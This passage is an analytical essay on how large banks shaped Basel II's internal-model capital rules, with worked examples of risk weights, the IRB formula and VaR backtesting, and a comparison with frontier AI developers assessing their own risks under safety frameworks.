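# How large banks shaped Basel II's internal-model rules, and what that implies for AI developers' self-assessment of risk

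## Bank capital rules and the comparison with AI

In June 2004 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, published Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital. Capital is the funding that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors and other lenders suffer any. Under the earlier agreement, Basel I, regulators decided how risky each type of loan was. Basel II let a bank, with its supervisor's permission, use its own risk estimates to calculate how much capital its loans required. Large banks and their associations had campaigned since 1993 to use their own models. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, critics argued that the banks had in effect written their own rules.

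A similar arrangement is emerging in artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, assess their models' dangers under their own policies, and lawmakers have begun to base rules on those policies.

### Why banks must hold capital

A bank lends out money that mostly belongs to other people. Suppose it has lent 100 million, of which 92 million came from depositors and other lenders and 8 million, its capital, came from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay 5 million, the bank's capital falls to 3 million and it can still repay every depositor. If borrowers fail to repay 10 million, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent. Regulatory capital is the amount of such loss-absorbing funding, mainly shareholders' equity, that the rules require a bank to have.

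Governments require banks to hold a minimum amount of equity capital because much of the cost of a bank failure falls on outsiders. Weber (2010), in *New Governance, Financial Regulation, and Challenges to Legitimacy*, names two such costs. Taxpayers may have to pay for a rescue, and the expectation of a rescue encourages risk-taking, which economists call moral hazard. Failures can also spread through the financial system and damage the wider economy. A capital requirement provides a cushion against both. It also works as what Weber calls a risk tax, since a riskier line of business needs more capital. If risk is underestimated, the requirement will be too low to serve either function well.

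Capital is expensive for a bank's owners because they give up the higher return that comes from borrowing more. If the loans in the example earn 1 million a year after all costs, the return on 8 million of equity is 12.5%. If the bank could replace half of that equity with debt at 5% interest, profit would fall to 0.8 million, but the return on the remaining 4 million would rise to 20%. The owners would carry more risk, and so would everyone who might have to pay for a failure. *Why Basel II Failed and Why Any Basel III is Doomed* (Lall, 2009) describes capital as money "lying dormant" that the bank could otherwise lend, which is misleading because capital is a source of funds and the 8 million is already out on loan. The paper's main point, that a tiny percentage cut in required capital can be worth billions of pounds to a very large bank, still holds.

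### Basel I and risk-weighted assets

The simplest capital rule would require a bank to hold capital equal to a fixed percentage of its assets. The Basel Committee considered such a ratio but preferred one that varied with risk, which it set out in *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), the first international accord, now known as Basel I. The Committee argued that a risk-based ratio allowed fairer comparison between countries, could cover commitments that do not appear on a bank's balance sheet, and did not discourage banks from holding safe assets.

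The method has two steps. The bank multiplies each asset by a percentage, its risk weight, and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets. Its capital must then come to at least 8% of that total:

required capital = 8% × the sum of (each asset × its risk weight)

A loan to a private company had a weight of 100%, so a loan of 100 million counted as 100 million of risk-weighted assets, and the bank needed 8 million of capital for it. Loans of the same size to other borrowers required less capital.

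| 100 million lent to | Risk weight | Risk-weighted assets | Required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private company | 100% | 100 million | 8 million |
| Home buyers, secured by a mortgage on the home | 50% | 50 million | 4 million |
| A bank in an OECD country | 20% | 20 million | 1.6 million |
| The government of an OECD country | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a group of mostly rich countries. National authorities could choose one further weight, of 10%, for some public bodies.

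At least half of the capital had to be "tier 1", meaning shareholders' equity and published reserves. The rest could be "tier 2", which included some long-term debt that ranks behind a bank's other debts. Banks converted promises to lend into equivalent loans. A two-year credit line of 100 million to a company counted as a loan of 50 million and so required 4 million of capital. A line of one year or less required no capital.

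The Basel Committee conceded that Basel I's risk weights involved "broad-brush judgements" and said that they should not replace a bank's commercial judgement in pricing. Lall describes two ways in which banks soon exploited gaps in the weights. Every private company had the same weight, so a bank could shift its lending to riskier companies, which paid higher interest, without needing more capital. It could also sell loans to a separate legal entity that issued securities against them, a technique called securitisation. This removed the loans from the bank's balance sheet, although the bank often kept much of the risk through guarantees and credit lines. Capital levels had risen sharply after Basel I took effect, but by the late 1990s they were beginning to decline. Regulators therefore had a reason, independent of the banks' demands, to want a measure closer to the real risk.

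### Who writes the standards, and what force they have

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), which despite its name consisted of eleven rich countries, set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after Bankhaus Herstatt failed in West Germany. Its members are central banks and supervisory authorities; no commercial bank has a seat. According to the Committee's *Organisation and governance*, it now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, four of them American: the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Basel II was written before the Committee expanded in 2009 and 2014, by a much smaller group that Lall lists as the G10 countries, Luxembourg and Spain.

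The Basel Committee's *Charter* states that the Committee has no formal supranational authority and that its decisions, which members take by consensus, lack legal force. Members commit to putting the standards into their national rules, and they may go beyond the agreed minimum. Banks therefore answer to national law rather than to the Committee. If an industry loses a point in Basel, it can press it again when each country writes its own version.

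Two trade associations recur in the history of Basel II. The Institute of International Finance (IIF) was founded in 1983 in response to the international debt crisis, according to the SME Finance Forum's *The Institute of International Finance*. It has about 400 members from more than 60 countries and campaigns on issues including bank capital standards (IIF, *Who We Are*). The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) began in 1985, when a small group of mostly New York dealers wanted standard terms for interest rate swaps (ISDA, *Marking a Milestone*, 2025). These swaps are contracts to exchange one stream of interest payments for another.

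### The three pillars of Basel II

In January 1996 the Basel Committee had already amended Basel I to require capital against losses from movements in market prices, and it allowed banks to calculate that requirement with their own value-at-risk models. These models estimate the loss that a portfolio should not exceed over a set period with a set probability. Loans mattered more, because the main risk for most banks is that borrowers fail to repay.

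The Basel Committee's *Basel II* (2004) has three pillars, and Pillar 1 sets the minimum capital requirements. It kept the 8% ratio but made a loan's risk weight depend on which method the bank used. In the standardised approach, the regulator sets the weights, using finer categories than Basel I and the grades that commercial rating agencies give to borrowers. In the internal ratings-based approach (IRB), the bank supplies risk estimates, such as the chance that a borrower defaults within a year, and the regulator supplies the formula that turns them into a capital requirement. The corporate loan of 100 million, which always needed 8 million of capital under Basel I, could need more or less under the IRB, depending partly on the bank's own view of the borrower.

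Under Pillar 2, supervisors review how a bank assesses its own need for capital and should expect it to hold more than the minimum. Pillar 3 requires banks to disclose information about their risks, on the theory that investors will then penalise reckless banks.

The Basel Committee called the greater use of banks' internal assessments a significant innovation and attached detailed minimum conditions to it. The Committee did not accept the results of banks' complete credit-risk models as the capital requirement, although that further step was under discussion. In Basel II's treatment of loans, "internal models" therefore means the bank's own inputs to a public formula. The Committee wanted to keep the total amount of capital in the banking system roughly the same while giving banks an incentive to adopt the more advanced methods.

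### Access, influence and harm

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry controls or strongly influences the rules that govern it, benefiting itself and harming the public. Lall argues that large international banks captured Basel II, and that this harmed smaller banks, competitors in emerging markets and, above all, financial stability. Weber is more cautious, arguing that reliance on internal models left regulators open to "literal and softer forms" of capture. In a softer form, regulators who depend on an industry for expertise may come to see a problem as the industry does, even without any pressure.

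An accusation of capture combines claims about access, influence and harm, and each needs its own evidence. Access means an industry can put its case to the regulator. Influence means the regulator wrote a different rule than it otherwise would have. Harm means that rule left the public worse off.

It is easy to show that banks had access to the Basel Committee, but access is weak evidence of influence. The Committee routinely takes written comments and meets interested parties, and the introduction to Basel II credits the drafters' frequent contact with the industry. Banks also don't always get the changes they ask for. When they commented on the draft of Basel I, the Committee accepted some amendments but refused others that would have weakened its emphasis on high-quality capital.

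Influence is harder to establish, as another decision from 1988 shows. The draft had offered two ways to treat loans to foreign countries: one weight for all of them, or a lower weight for a group of countries with good credit. Banks and their associations overwhelmingly favoured the second option, and the Basel Committee chose it. But the drafters gave most importance to a different argument, that the member states of the European Community had committed themselves to treating claims on one another's governments and banks alike. The Committee may have chosen the option because the banks asked for it, or because several governments wanted the same thing.

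Industry influence does not always cause harm. In Lall's account, Basel I came about partly because of industry complaints. After the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, American banks had to meet stricter capital rules at home, and they objected that foreign rivals, particularly Japanese banks, could operate with less capital. American regulators responded by seeking a common minimum for all international banks. The American banks had complained out of self-interest, but as a result banks elsewhere had to hold more capital.

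Lall cites official forecasts that large banks would need less capital under Basel II, while smaller ones would need slightly more. These forecasts are strong evidence that large banks benefited from the rules, but weaker evidence that they influenced them, because the Committee had announced that it meant to reward banks for adopting advanced methods. Showing capture would also require evidence of what the banks asked for, when they asked, and what the regulators had intended before then.

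### Safety frameworks in AI

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which severe risks it tests for, what thresholds it uses, and what it does when a model reaches them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), for example, covers biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to speed up its own development. For each risk, OpenAI defines a "High" level, at which a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" level, at which it could open up new ones. Models at the High level need sufficient safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the test results and safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

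Such documents began as voluntary policies. Framework-based regulation is law that requires developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework but leaves most of its content to them. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a range of regulation from broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, to specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities by a prescribed procedure. Framework-based regulation lies towards the principles end. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better but provide less certainty and cost more to enforce.

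Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles. They reason that the risks are poorly understood and change fast, that developers are best placed to devise new safety practices, and that regulators, who have limited expertise and information, can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Bank regulators turned to internal models for much the same reasons. In Weber's account, banks had become too complex for outsiders to measure, and the banks' own models seemed likely to close the gap in knowledge. He concludes that the reform created more problems than it solved.

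The AI proposal addresses this problem, at least on paper. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. They therefore want regulators and third parties to monitor compliance closely, governments to build expertise urgently, and the rules to become more specific over time. Without that oversight, the law would give authority to a company's own judgement of its risks. The company would also have more discretion than a bank has under the IRB. Banks put their estimates into a formula that regulators wrote, whereas a developer under a purely framework-based law largely chooses its own thresholds and decides what happens when a model crosses them.

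The comparison raises two questions. Did large banks shape the rules that let them assess their own risks, or did regulators allow this for their own reasons? Are frontier AI developers now shaping similar rules for themselves? The answers may differ, and showing that either group shaped the rules would not establish whether harm resulted.

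## What a large bank gained by measuring its own credit risk

Banks compared Basel I's flat 8% requirement for company loans with their economic capital, the amount they calculated they should hold. Where the requirement was higher, the extra capital lowered the return to shareholders, and banks first responded by finding ways around the risk weights. The same gap later gave large banks a reason to want the rules to use their own estimates.

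### How banks exploited Basel I

Regulatory arbitrage here means reducing the capital requirement without reducing the risk. A bank could gain by choosing riskier companies within the same risk weight. Suppose it can lend 100 million either to a company with a 0.05% chance of defaulting within a year or to one with a 5% chance, and would lose 45% of the loan in a default. Its average loss would be about 0.02 million a year on the safer loan and 2.25 million on the riskier one. If the riskier company pays 3 percentage points more in interest, the bank earns an extra 3 million a year and keeps almost 0.8 million of it after the higher losses. Basel I required 8 million of capital for either loan, so the riskier one raises the annual return on that capital by nearly 10 percentage points.

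Securitisation could free all 8 million of the capital required for 100 million of corporate loans. The entity that bought the loans often funded the purchase by issuing short-term securities, which it had to keep replacing. Lall notes that regulators treated the transfer as a true sale even when the bank had promised the entity a credit line in case it could not find buyers for new securities. A credit line of a year or less required no capital either, so the bank could face no capital requirement for loans it might have to finance again in a crisis. Banks gained most by securitising safe loans, for which the 8% requirement was furthest above economic capital, so they had reason to sell those and keep the riskier ones.

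### The formula for a corporate loan

For banks that qualified for the IRB approach, Basel II replaced the single risk weight for corporate loans with a formula. The formula, set out in the accord's text published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), calculates the capital requirement from four inputs. Banks could apply to use the foundation version, in which the regulator supplied most of these inputs, or the advanced version, in which the bank did.

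| Input | Foundation IRB | Advanced IRB |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of default (PD): the chance that the borrower defaults within a year | Bank's estimate | Bank's estimate |
| Loss given default (LGD): the share of the loan lost in a default | Set by the regulator, at 45% for an ordinary unsecured loan | Bank's estimate |
| Exposure at default (EAD): the amount owed at the time of default | Regulator's method | Bank's estimate |
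| Maturity (M): the remaining life of the loan in years | Usually fixed at 2.5 | Calculated from the loan's terms |

The regulator fixed everything else, including a minimum PD of 0.03% for companies and banks. The formula has four steps:

R = 0.12 × s + 0.24 × (1 − s), where s = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

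risk-weighted assets = 12.5 × K × EAD

N converts a number into a probability using the standard normal distribution (the bell curve), and G does the reverse. K is the capital required per unit of lending. A loan of 100 million with a PD of 1%, an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years illustrates each term.

R is a correlation that measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes depend on the state of the economy, and so how likely they are to fail together. The formula gives almost 0.24 for the safest companies, close to 0.12 for the riskiest, and 0.19 for this loan.

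The term beginning with N is the default rate in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse. An ordinary year's rate of 1% becomes 14%. With an LGD of 45%, the loss in that year is 6.3 million per 100 million lent. The formula then subtracts the average annual loss of 0.45 million, which leaves 5.9 million. It does this because banks should cover expected losses with provisions, money they have already set aside. Any shortfall in provisions counts separately against the bank's capital.

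The final part of K adjusts for maturity, since a longer loan has more time to deteriorate. A one-year loan needs no adjustment, but a maturity of 2.5 years raises the requirement by 26%, to 7.4 million. Multiplying by 12.5, the inverse of 8%, gives risk-weighted assets of 92.3 million. This is a risk weight of about 92%, which matches the 92.32% in the Committee's table of illustrative weights.

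If the bank estimates the PD at 0.5% instead, the same steps give a weight of about 70% (69.61% in the Committee's table) and a requirement of 5.6 million. Halving the estimate lowers the requirement by 1.8 million, or about a quarter. The bank could pay that out to shareholders or use it to support another 33 million of similar loans.

A bank on the advanced IRB approach could also change its estimate of loss given default (LGD). The capital requirement (K) is proportional to LGD, so reducing the estimate from 45% to 30% cuts the requirement by a third.

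| PD | LGD | Risk weight | Capital for a 100 million loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 45% | 19.65% | 1.6 million |
| 0.5% | 45% | 69.61% | 5.6 million |
| 1% | 45% | 92.32% | 7.4 million |
| 5% | 45% | 149.86% | 12.0 million |
| 1% | 30% | 61.55% | 4.9 million |
| 0.5% | 30% | 46.41% | 3.7 million |

Halving the PD and cutting the LGD by a third would together halve the requirement. These figures leave out a scaling factor of 1.06, which the Committee applied to all credit-risk-weighted assets under the IRB approach. With that factor, the loan in the example requires 7.8 million in capital at a PD of 1% and 5.9 million at 0.5%. The current Basel rules, as the BIS sets them out, use the same four inputs.

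### The banks' case

The banks argued that capital requirements should depend on risk. According to Lall, they complained that Basel I treated a loan to a secure blue-chip company like a retail customer's overdraft. A bank could use its own records on borrowers to tell such loans apart. Under the internal ratings-based approach (IRB), a bank needs 1.6 million of capital for every 100 million lent to a company with a 0.05% probability of default, and 12 million if the probability is 5%. Basel I required 8 million for both.

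This difference also weakens the incentive for arbitrage. In the earlier example, the riskier loan brought in almost 0.8 million more a year on the same capital. Under the IRB it would require over seven times as much capital as the safer loan, so it would earn a lower return on capital. A bank would also have less reason to sell its safest loans, because their capital requirement would no longer be far above the bank's own estimate of what they needed.

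The banks' third argument was that estimating PDs would improve the way they ran themselves, because a bank that does so has to grade its borrowers, keep records of defaults and check its grades against what happened. The Committee shared this hope. The aims stated in the Basel Committee's *Results of the fifth quantitative impact study (QIS 5)* (2006) include matching capital more closely to risk and encouraging banks to identify their risks and manage them better.

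The drafters knew that banks might choose whichever method gave the lowest capital requirement. According to the BIS text, a bank that adopted the IRB for part of its business was expected to extend it across the group, under a plan agreed with its supervisor. The plan was not to be motivated by a wish to minimise the capital charge, and the bank could return to a simpler approach only in extraordinary circumstances. These rules limited a bank's choice between methods, but a bank using the IRB still had an interest in low estimates. A bank could lower its requirement under Basel I only by changing what it lent or where it held the loans, whereas under the IRB a new estimate could lower the requirement for an unchanged loan.

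### What the impact studies forecast

Before Basel II took effect, regulators asked banks to work out how much capital they would need under it. Lall cites three of these exercises to argue that the accord failed in its first aim of maintaining the overall level of capital in the banking system. According to Lall, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation estimated in the earliest exercise, in 2003, that average capital at American banks using the most advanced approach would fall by 18–29%, and by more than 40% at some of them.

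The US agencies launched the fourth quantitative impact study, QIS-4, in October 2004, and 26 American institutions submitted data. The Federal Reserve's *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006), issued jointly with three other agencies, confirms Lall's figure of 15.5% for the fall in the institutions' combined capital requirement. That figure includes an allowance for reserves, without which the fall was 12.5%. The median institution's requirement fell by 26%, and its requirement for tier 1 capital, the higher-quality part, fell by 31%.

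These are falls in required capital, and banks often hold more than the minimum. Lall estimated that American banks' capital could have dropped by as much as $220 billion, but he seems to have assumed that actual capital would fall in step with the requirement. American banks also had to meet a leverage ratio, a minimum ratio of capital to total assets regardless of their risk, which QIS-4 did not account for. The study also left out the scaling factor of 1.06, so it somewhat overstated the fall under the accord as published.

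The fifth study, QIS-5, used data from 382 banks in 32 countries, including limited data from QIS-4. The Basel Committee counted a bank as large, or "Group 1", if it was diversified, operated internationally and had more than €3 billion of tier 1 capital. All others were in Group 2. For banks in the G10 countries, which here meant all 13 countries then on the Committee, the changes from Basel I were as follows.

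| Approach | Large banks (number supplying data) | Smaller banks (number supplying data) |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised | +1.7% (30) | −1.3% (130) |
| Foundation IRB | −1.3% (43) | −12.3% (108) |
| Advanced IRB | −7.1% (62) | −26.7% (12) |
| The approach each bank was most likely to use | −6.8% | −11.3% |

Lall gives the fall for banks on the advanced IRB as 7.1–26.7%, but in the study 7.1% is the average for large banks and 26.7% is the average for only 12 smaller banks. He contrasts these figures with a rise of 1.7% under the standardised approach, as evidence that smaller institutions would lose out. That rise is also an average for large banks, and none of the large G10 banks in the sample planned to use the standardised approach. The smaller G10 banks could expect a slight fall under it. Under the approaches they were most likely to use, they could expect a bigger fall than the large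 banks, mainly because they did more retail and mortgage lending.

QIS-5 therefore doesn't show that smaller banks in rich countries would need more capital than before. Its figures for individual types of loan better support Lall's concern about competition. For large G10 banks, the capital requirement for residential mortgages fell by 28% under the standardised approach and by 64% under the IRB, so an IRB bank would need about half as much capital as a bank on the standardised approach for the same mortgages. The comparison is rough because the samples differed, but a small bank without a model would have been at a real disadvantage in competing for those loans.

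Banks that calculated their requirements under more than one approach provide the clearest measure of the incentive, because the comparison holds the bank and its loans constant. For large G10 banks, the foundation IRB approach required 13.3% less capital than the standardised approach, and the advanced IRB approach required 5.1% less than the foundation approach. Supervisors had warned that banks usually had poorer data for the approach they did not intend to use. Still, the Committee had intended part of the reduction as an incentive.

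### Lower risk or lower estimates

A fall in the capital requirement is justified if Basel I had overstated the risk. In the worked example, a bank that estimates a PD of 0.5% saves 1.8 million whether or not the estimate is right. If it is right, the saving corrects a crude risk weight. But if the true PD is 1%, the bank has a quarter less capital than the formula would require, and the saving benefits shareholders but makes the bank less safe.

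Some of the relief in the studies probably did reflect lower risk. In QIS-5, large G10 banks assigned a PD below 0.8% to almost 73% of their corporate lending, and the formula gives such loans weights well under 100% at an LGD of 45%. Assigning different PDs to different borrowers also lowers the average weight, even if the average PD stays the same. A portfolio split equally between companies with PDs of 0.1% and 2% has an average PD of just over 1%. Its average weight is 72%, compared with 92% if every company had a PD of 1%. This reduction comes from the shape of the regulator's formula, so the bank doesn't need optimistic estimates to get it.

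Mortgages partly support the same conclusion. The standardised approach, which did not depend on banks' models, already cut the capital requirement for them by 28%, so the Committee itself thought Basel I had been too strict. In QIS-4, however, the requirement for credit cards rose by 66%, and a new charge for operational risk, such as losses from fraud or failed systems, added 9 percentage points to the total.

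Other parts of the relief were less certain to last. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies concluded that the healthy economy of 2004 had lowered the QIS-4 results. Their analysis and work by some of the banks suggested that the capital requirement for certain portfolios could rise or fall by 20% or more over an economic cycle. An earlier study, conducted in the weaker economy of 2002, had forecast a fall of only 6% for American participants, although changes in the rules and the sample explain some of the difference from QIS-4.

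Basel II required LGD estimates to reflect the higher losses of a downturn, but only a handful of QIS-4 institutions had made that adjustment, and only for some portfolios. Even fewer had included costs such as those of recovering a bad loan. Many had less than the five to seven years of data that the rules required. In QIS-5, the Basel Committee found that banks had also tended to underestimate the effect of a downturn.

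Other errors made the capital requirements look too high. Many QIS-4 institutions lacked the systems to identify loans with collateral or guarantees that would have lowered their requirements, and a few chose cautious estimates where they had too little data. The American agencies could not tell whether the study had overstated or understated the capital that banks would eventually need. They did not check the banks' submissions, which were made on a best-efforts basis before the final rules existed. Still, the results worried the agencies enough that they extended the timetable for Basel II and added safeguards. The Committee acknowledged that good economic conditions had affected the figures, but it left the scaling factor at 1.06.

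The most telling evidence came from loans that several banks had made together. In the United States, one bank often arranges a large loan and sells shares of it to others, so they are all exposed to the same borrower on the same deal. The agencies asked some of the QIS-4 institutions for their estimates on a set of these loans. The resulting capital requirements varied significantly and were consistently lower at some institutions than at others. A similar exercise on mortgages with matching characteristics, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value, also found material differences. Overall, the agencies judged that the variation came more from differences in data and methods than from differences in what the banks had lent.

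The gap could be large. The middle half of the QIS-4 institutions had average LGDs of between 21.7% and 39.4% on loans to companies, banks and governments. For a 100 million corporate loan with a PD of 1% and a maturity of 2.5 years, those two figures would produce capital requirements of 3.6 million and 6.5 million. Part of this range reflects real differences between the institutions' loans. But when two banks give different estimates for the same loan, at least one is wrong, and their capital requirements differ even though the borrower is the same.

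The comparison of shared loans did not establish which banks were right, or whether any had chosen low figures on purpose; evidence on that came only after the models were in use. A supervisor would have had trouble telling from a bank's own default record whether its estimates were too low. Suppose a bank has 200 corporate loans and assumes a PD of 0.5%, so it expects one default a year. If the true PD is 1%, it should expect two. Even if defaults are independent, the bank would see one default or none in about 40% of years. In practice defaults cluster in recessions, so a run of good years could make the low estimate look accurate for much longer.

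## 1993 to 2001: how banks won the use of their own models

Banks first won the use of their own models for market risk, the risk of loss from changes in market prices, which Basel I had not covered. In April 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standardised capital charge for it, but by January 1996 it had agreed to accept banks' value-at-risk (VaR) models instead. Banks then sought to use their own models for loans too, and in January 2001 the Committee published a detailed method that relied on banks' internal ratings of borrowers.

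### The 1993 proposal and the test of banks' models

Under the 1993 proposal, banks would have calculated the charge from fixed features of each position. Lall's examples for debt securities and derivatives are maturity, credit rating and type of borrower. According to the Basel Committee's *An internal model-based approach to market risk capital requirements* (1995), the industry's main objections were that the method did not reward accurate measurement, gave too little credit for diversification and did not fit the systems banks already used. Banks would have had to measure the same risk twice, once for the regulator and once for themselves.

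According to Lall, the IIF pressed the first of these objections, and the Group of Thirty soon joined it in promoting VaR models. Lall describes the Group as an association of senior bankers, but *Banking on the public* (Blom, 2011) cites research that treats it as a hybrid of public and private interests. Support for the models may therefore not have come from banks alone.

Banks' risk management had improved quickly since the early 1990s, and the Committee was willing to listen to them partly because it did not want a crude rule to discourage further progress. In the second half of 1994, it tested their models. A task force assembled a portfolio of about 350 positions, and fifteen banks in the major G10 countries calculated the portfolio's VaR as of the same date, using a ten-day period and a probability of 99%.

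The raw results were "quite disparate". Some banks had interpreted the positions differently, and the banks' methods for options varied in sophistication. After the Committee allowed for both problems, slightly over half of the results were reasonably close, but significant dispersion remained.

The Committee had so far allowed only for the input errors and the options, and it attributed much of the remaining variation to choices that a rule could restrict. For example, some banks estimated volatility from a few months of prices and others from several years, and banks combined the risks from interest rates, currencies and shares in different ways. Lall finds it surprising that the Committee went on to accept the models, because he believes the dispersion persisted after the Committee had controlled for the causes of systematic differences. But it had not yet controlled for these choices.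 The test therefore gave the Committee grounds for standardising parts of the models, though it did not show that standardised models would agree.

### The conditions for using a VaR model

In April 1995 the Committee proposed to accept internal models on certain conditions. *Landmark development*, a retrospective in the trade magazine *Risk*, calls this a "dramatic departure" from the 1993 plan.

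Historical simulation is one common way to calculate VaR. The bank takes its current portfolio and works out what it would have gained or lost under each of the price movements in some past period. The 99% VaR is the loss that only 1% of those results exceed. VaR depends heavily on the period used, since a calm year produces a low figure.

The Committee fixed the probability at 99% and the holding period at ten trading days, to reflect the time a bank might need to sell its positions in a difficult market. It also required at least one year of price history. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) reports further tests in which this one-year minimum helped to reduce the differences between banks. The capital requirement was the higher of two figures:

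- the previous day's VaR
- the average VaR over the last 60 business days, multiplied by at least 3

Suppose a portfolio's daily results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 million. Its one-day 99% VaR is 2.33 million. Multiplying by the square root of ten gives a ten-day VaR of 7.4 million, and applying the multiplier of 3 gives a capital requirement of 22 million.

The multiplier was the Committee's main protection against errors in the models. Extreme price movements happen more often than a normal distribution implies, past correlations can break down, and a bank may be unable to sell when everyone else is selling. The Committee also wanted capital to cover losses that built up over more than ten days. It gave these reasons for a multiplier but published no calculation showing why it should be 3.

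### What banks gained and failed to gain in 1996

The Committee's overview says that the main feature of its 1995 proposal was "to respond to the industry's request" to use internal models. This is unusually direct evidence of the industry's influence, because it comes from the regulator. Lall later wrote in *Reforming Global Banking Standards* that Charles Dallara, the IIF's managing director, and Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa, the Committee's chairman, met at a social occasion in March 1995 and agreed to hold informal, strictly confidential discussions. Lall traces the 1996 amendment to these talks. They may have affected its final terms, but they are unlikely to explain the decision to accept models in principle, because the Committee had already tested the models in 1994 and published its proposal only a month after the meeting.

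Banks welcomed the 1995 proposal and asked for easier terms. They got some of them.

| What banks asked for | The Committee's decision in January 1996 |
|---|---|
| A lower multiplier, or none | Refused: the minimum stayed at 3 |
| No requirement to calculate VaR over two different historical periods | Accepted |
| Recognition of correlations between different types of market risk | Accepted, if the supervisor found the bank's method sound |
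| Removal of a floor on the modelled charge for specific risk | Refused: the floor stayed at 50% of the standardised charge |

The concession on correlations could greatly reduce a bank's capital requirement. Suppose a bank has a VaR of 10 million for each of four types of risk (interest rates, currencies, shares and commodities). Under the 1995 proposal, the bank would have added these up to get 40 million. If the four risks are uncorrelated, the combined VaR is 20 million, and after the multiplier of three the requirement falls from 120 million to 60 million. More than half of the fifteen banks in the 1994 test had added the figures up, so the rule the Committee gave up matched common practice.

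Specific risk is the risk that an individual security moves differently from the market, for example because its issuer is in trouble. The Committee kept the floor because banks had provided little evidence that their models captured this risk for debt securities, but it offered to reconsider if the industry developed a reasonable method. The Basel Committee's *Amendment to the capital accord to incorporate market risks* (2005) dates the next revision to September 1997, and the Open Risk Manual's *BCBS 24 A* records that this revision removed the floor. The Basel Committee's *Modifications to the market risk amendment* instead imposed a surcharge on banks whose models did not adequately capture defaults and other sudden events. For these banks, the multiplier on specific risk was in effect 4. The banks therefore got the floor removed within two years of the Committee's decision to keep it,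 although on stricter terms than they had requested.

In a December 1996 press release, the Basel Committee (1996) reported estimates from the actual portfolios of several major banks, which showed that internal models generally produced a lower capital charge than the standardised approach, even with the multiplier of 3. The Committee considered this appropriate because the models recognised diversification and the lower charge would encourage banks to develop good models. American regulators required any bank with significant market risk to measure it with its own VaR model, rather than letting it choose between the two approaches (Federal Register, *Risk-Based Capital Standards*, 1996).

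### Backtesting

Backtesting compares a model's forecasts with what happened afterwards. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a bank compared each day's trading result with its one-day VaR. A day when the loss exceeded the VaR counted as an exception. An accurate 99% model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in a year of 250 trading days. The number of exceptions determined the multiplier.

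| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 |

In the yellow zone, the supervisor was to apply the increase unless the bank could show that its model was sound. In the red zone, the supervisor was to apply it automatically except in extraordinary circumstances, and the bank had to start improving its model at once. In severe cases, the supervisor could withdraw permission to use the model.

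The Committee used zones because no single cut-off could separate good models from bad ones. It calculated probabilities by assuming that exceptions occur independently, and these imply the following chances of a model falling in each zone.

| Share of days that the model really covers | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (an accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
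| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that covers 98% of days instead of 99% has twice as many exceptions as it should, but still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. A small shortfall in coverage can also cause a larger shortfall in capital. If results are normally distributed, a model that covers 97% of days produces a VaR about 19% too low.

The increases in the multiplier were just large enough to correct errors of this kind. Five exceptions in 250 days imply that the model covers 98% of days. With a normal distribution, an accurate VaR would be about 1.14 times that model's VaR, so the multiplier would have to rise from 3 to roughly 3.4. The higher multipliers followed the same approach, though the Committee chose them partly with extreme price movements in mind. If a model covers 97% of days, the multiplier for seven or eight exceptions brings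 the bank's capital to almost exactly what an accurate model would require. If the model covers only 95%, even a multiplier of 4 leaves the bank with about 6% less capital than it should have.

A bank with a weak model therefore had little to lose from the multiplier itself. It would hold too little capital until the exceptions accumulated, and then hold roughly the correct amount. The supervisor's power to reject the model or demand a better one was a stronger deterrent, but it depended on the supervisor's willingness to act.

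The Russian debt crisis of 1998 tested the models soon after the rules took effect. According to Lall, BankersRust, an American bank, reported trading losses above its one-day 99% VaR on five days in a single quarter. An accurate model would average fewer than one such day per quarter, and five were enough for the yellow zone. The International Monetary Fund warned in December 1998 that VaR models gave too little weight to extreme events. Lall writes that nobody on the Committee questioned their continued use in 1999, but this is difficult to verify because, as he also notes, the Committee met in private and published no record of its discussions.

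### The campaign for credit-risk models

Loans were harder to model than trading portfolios because banks could not check their estimates against a new result every day. But *The Basel Proposals*, an article in the trade publication GlobalCapital, says that many of the industry's more sophisticated participants ultimately wanted regulators to accept credit-risk models as they had accepted market-risk models.

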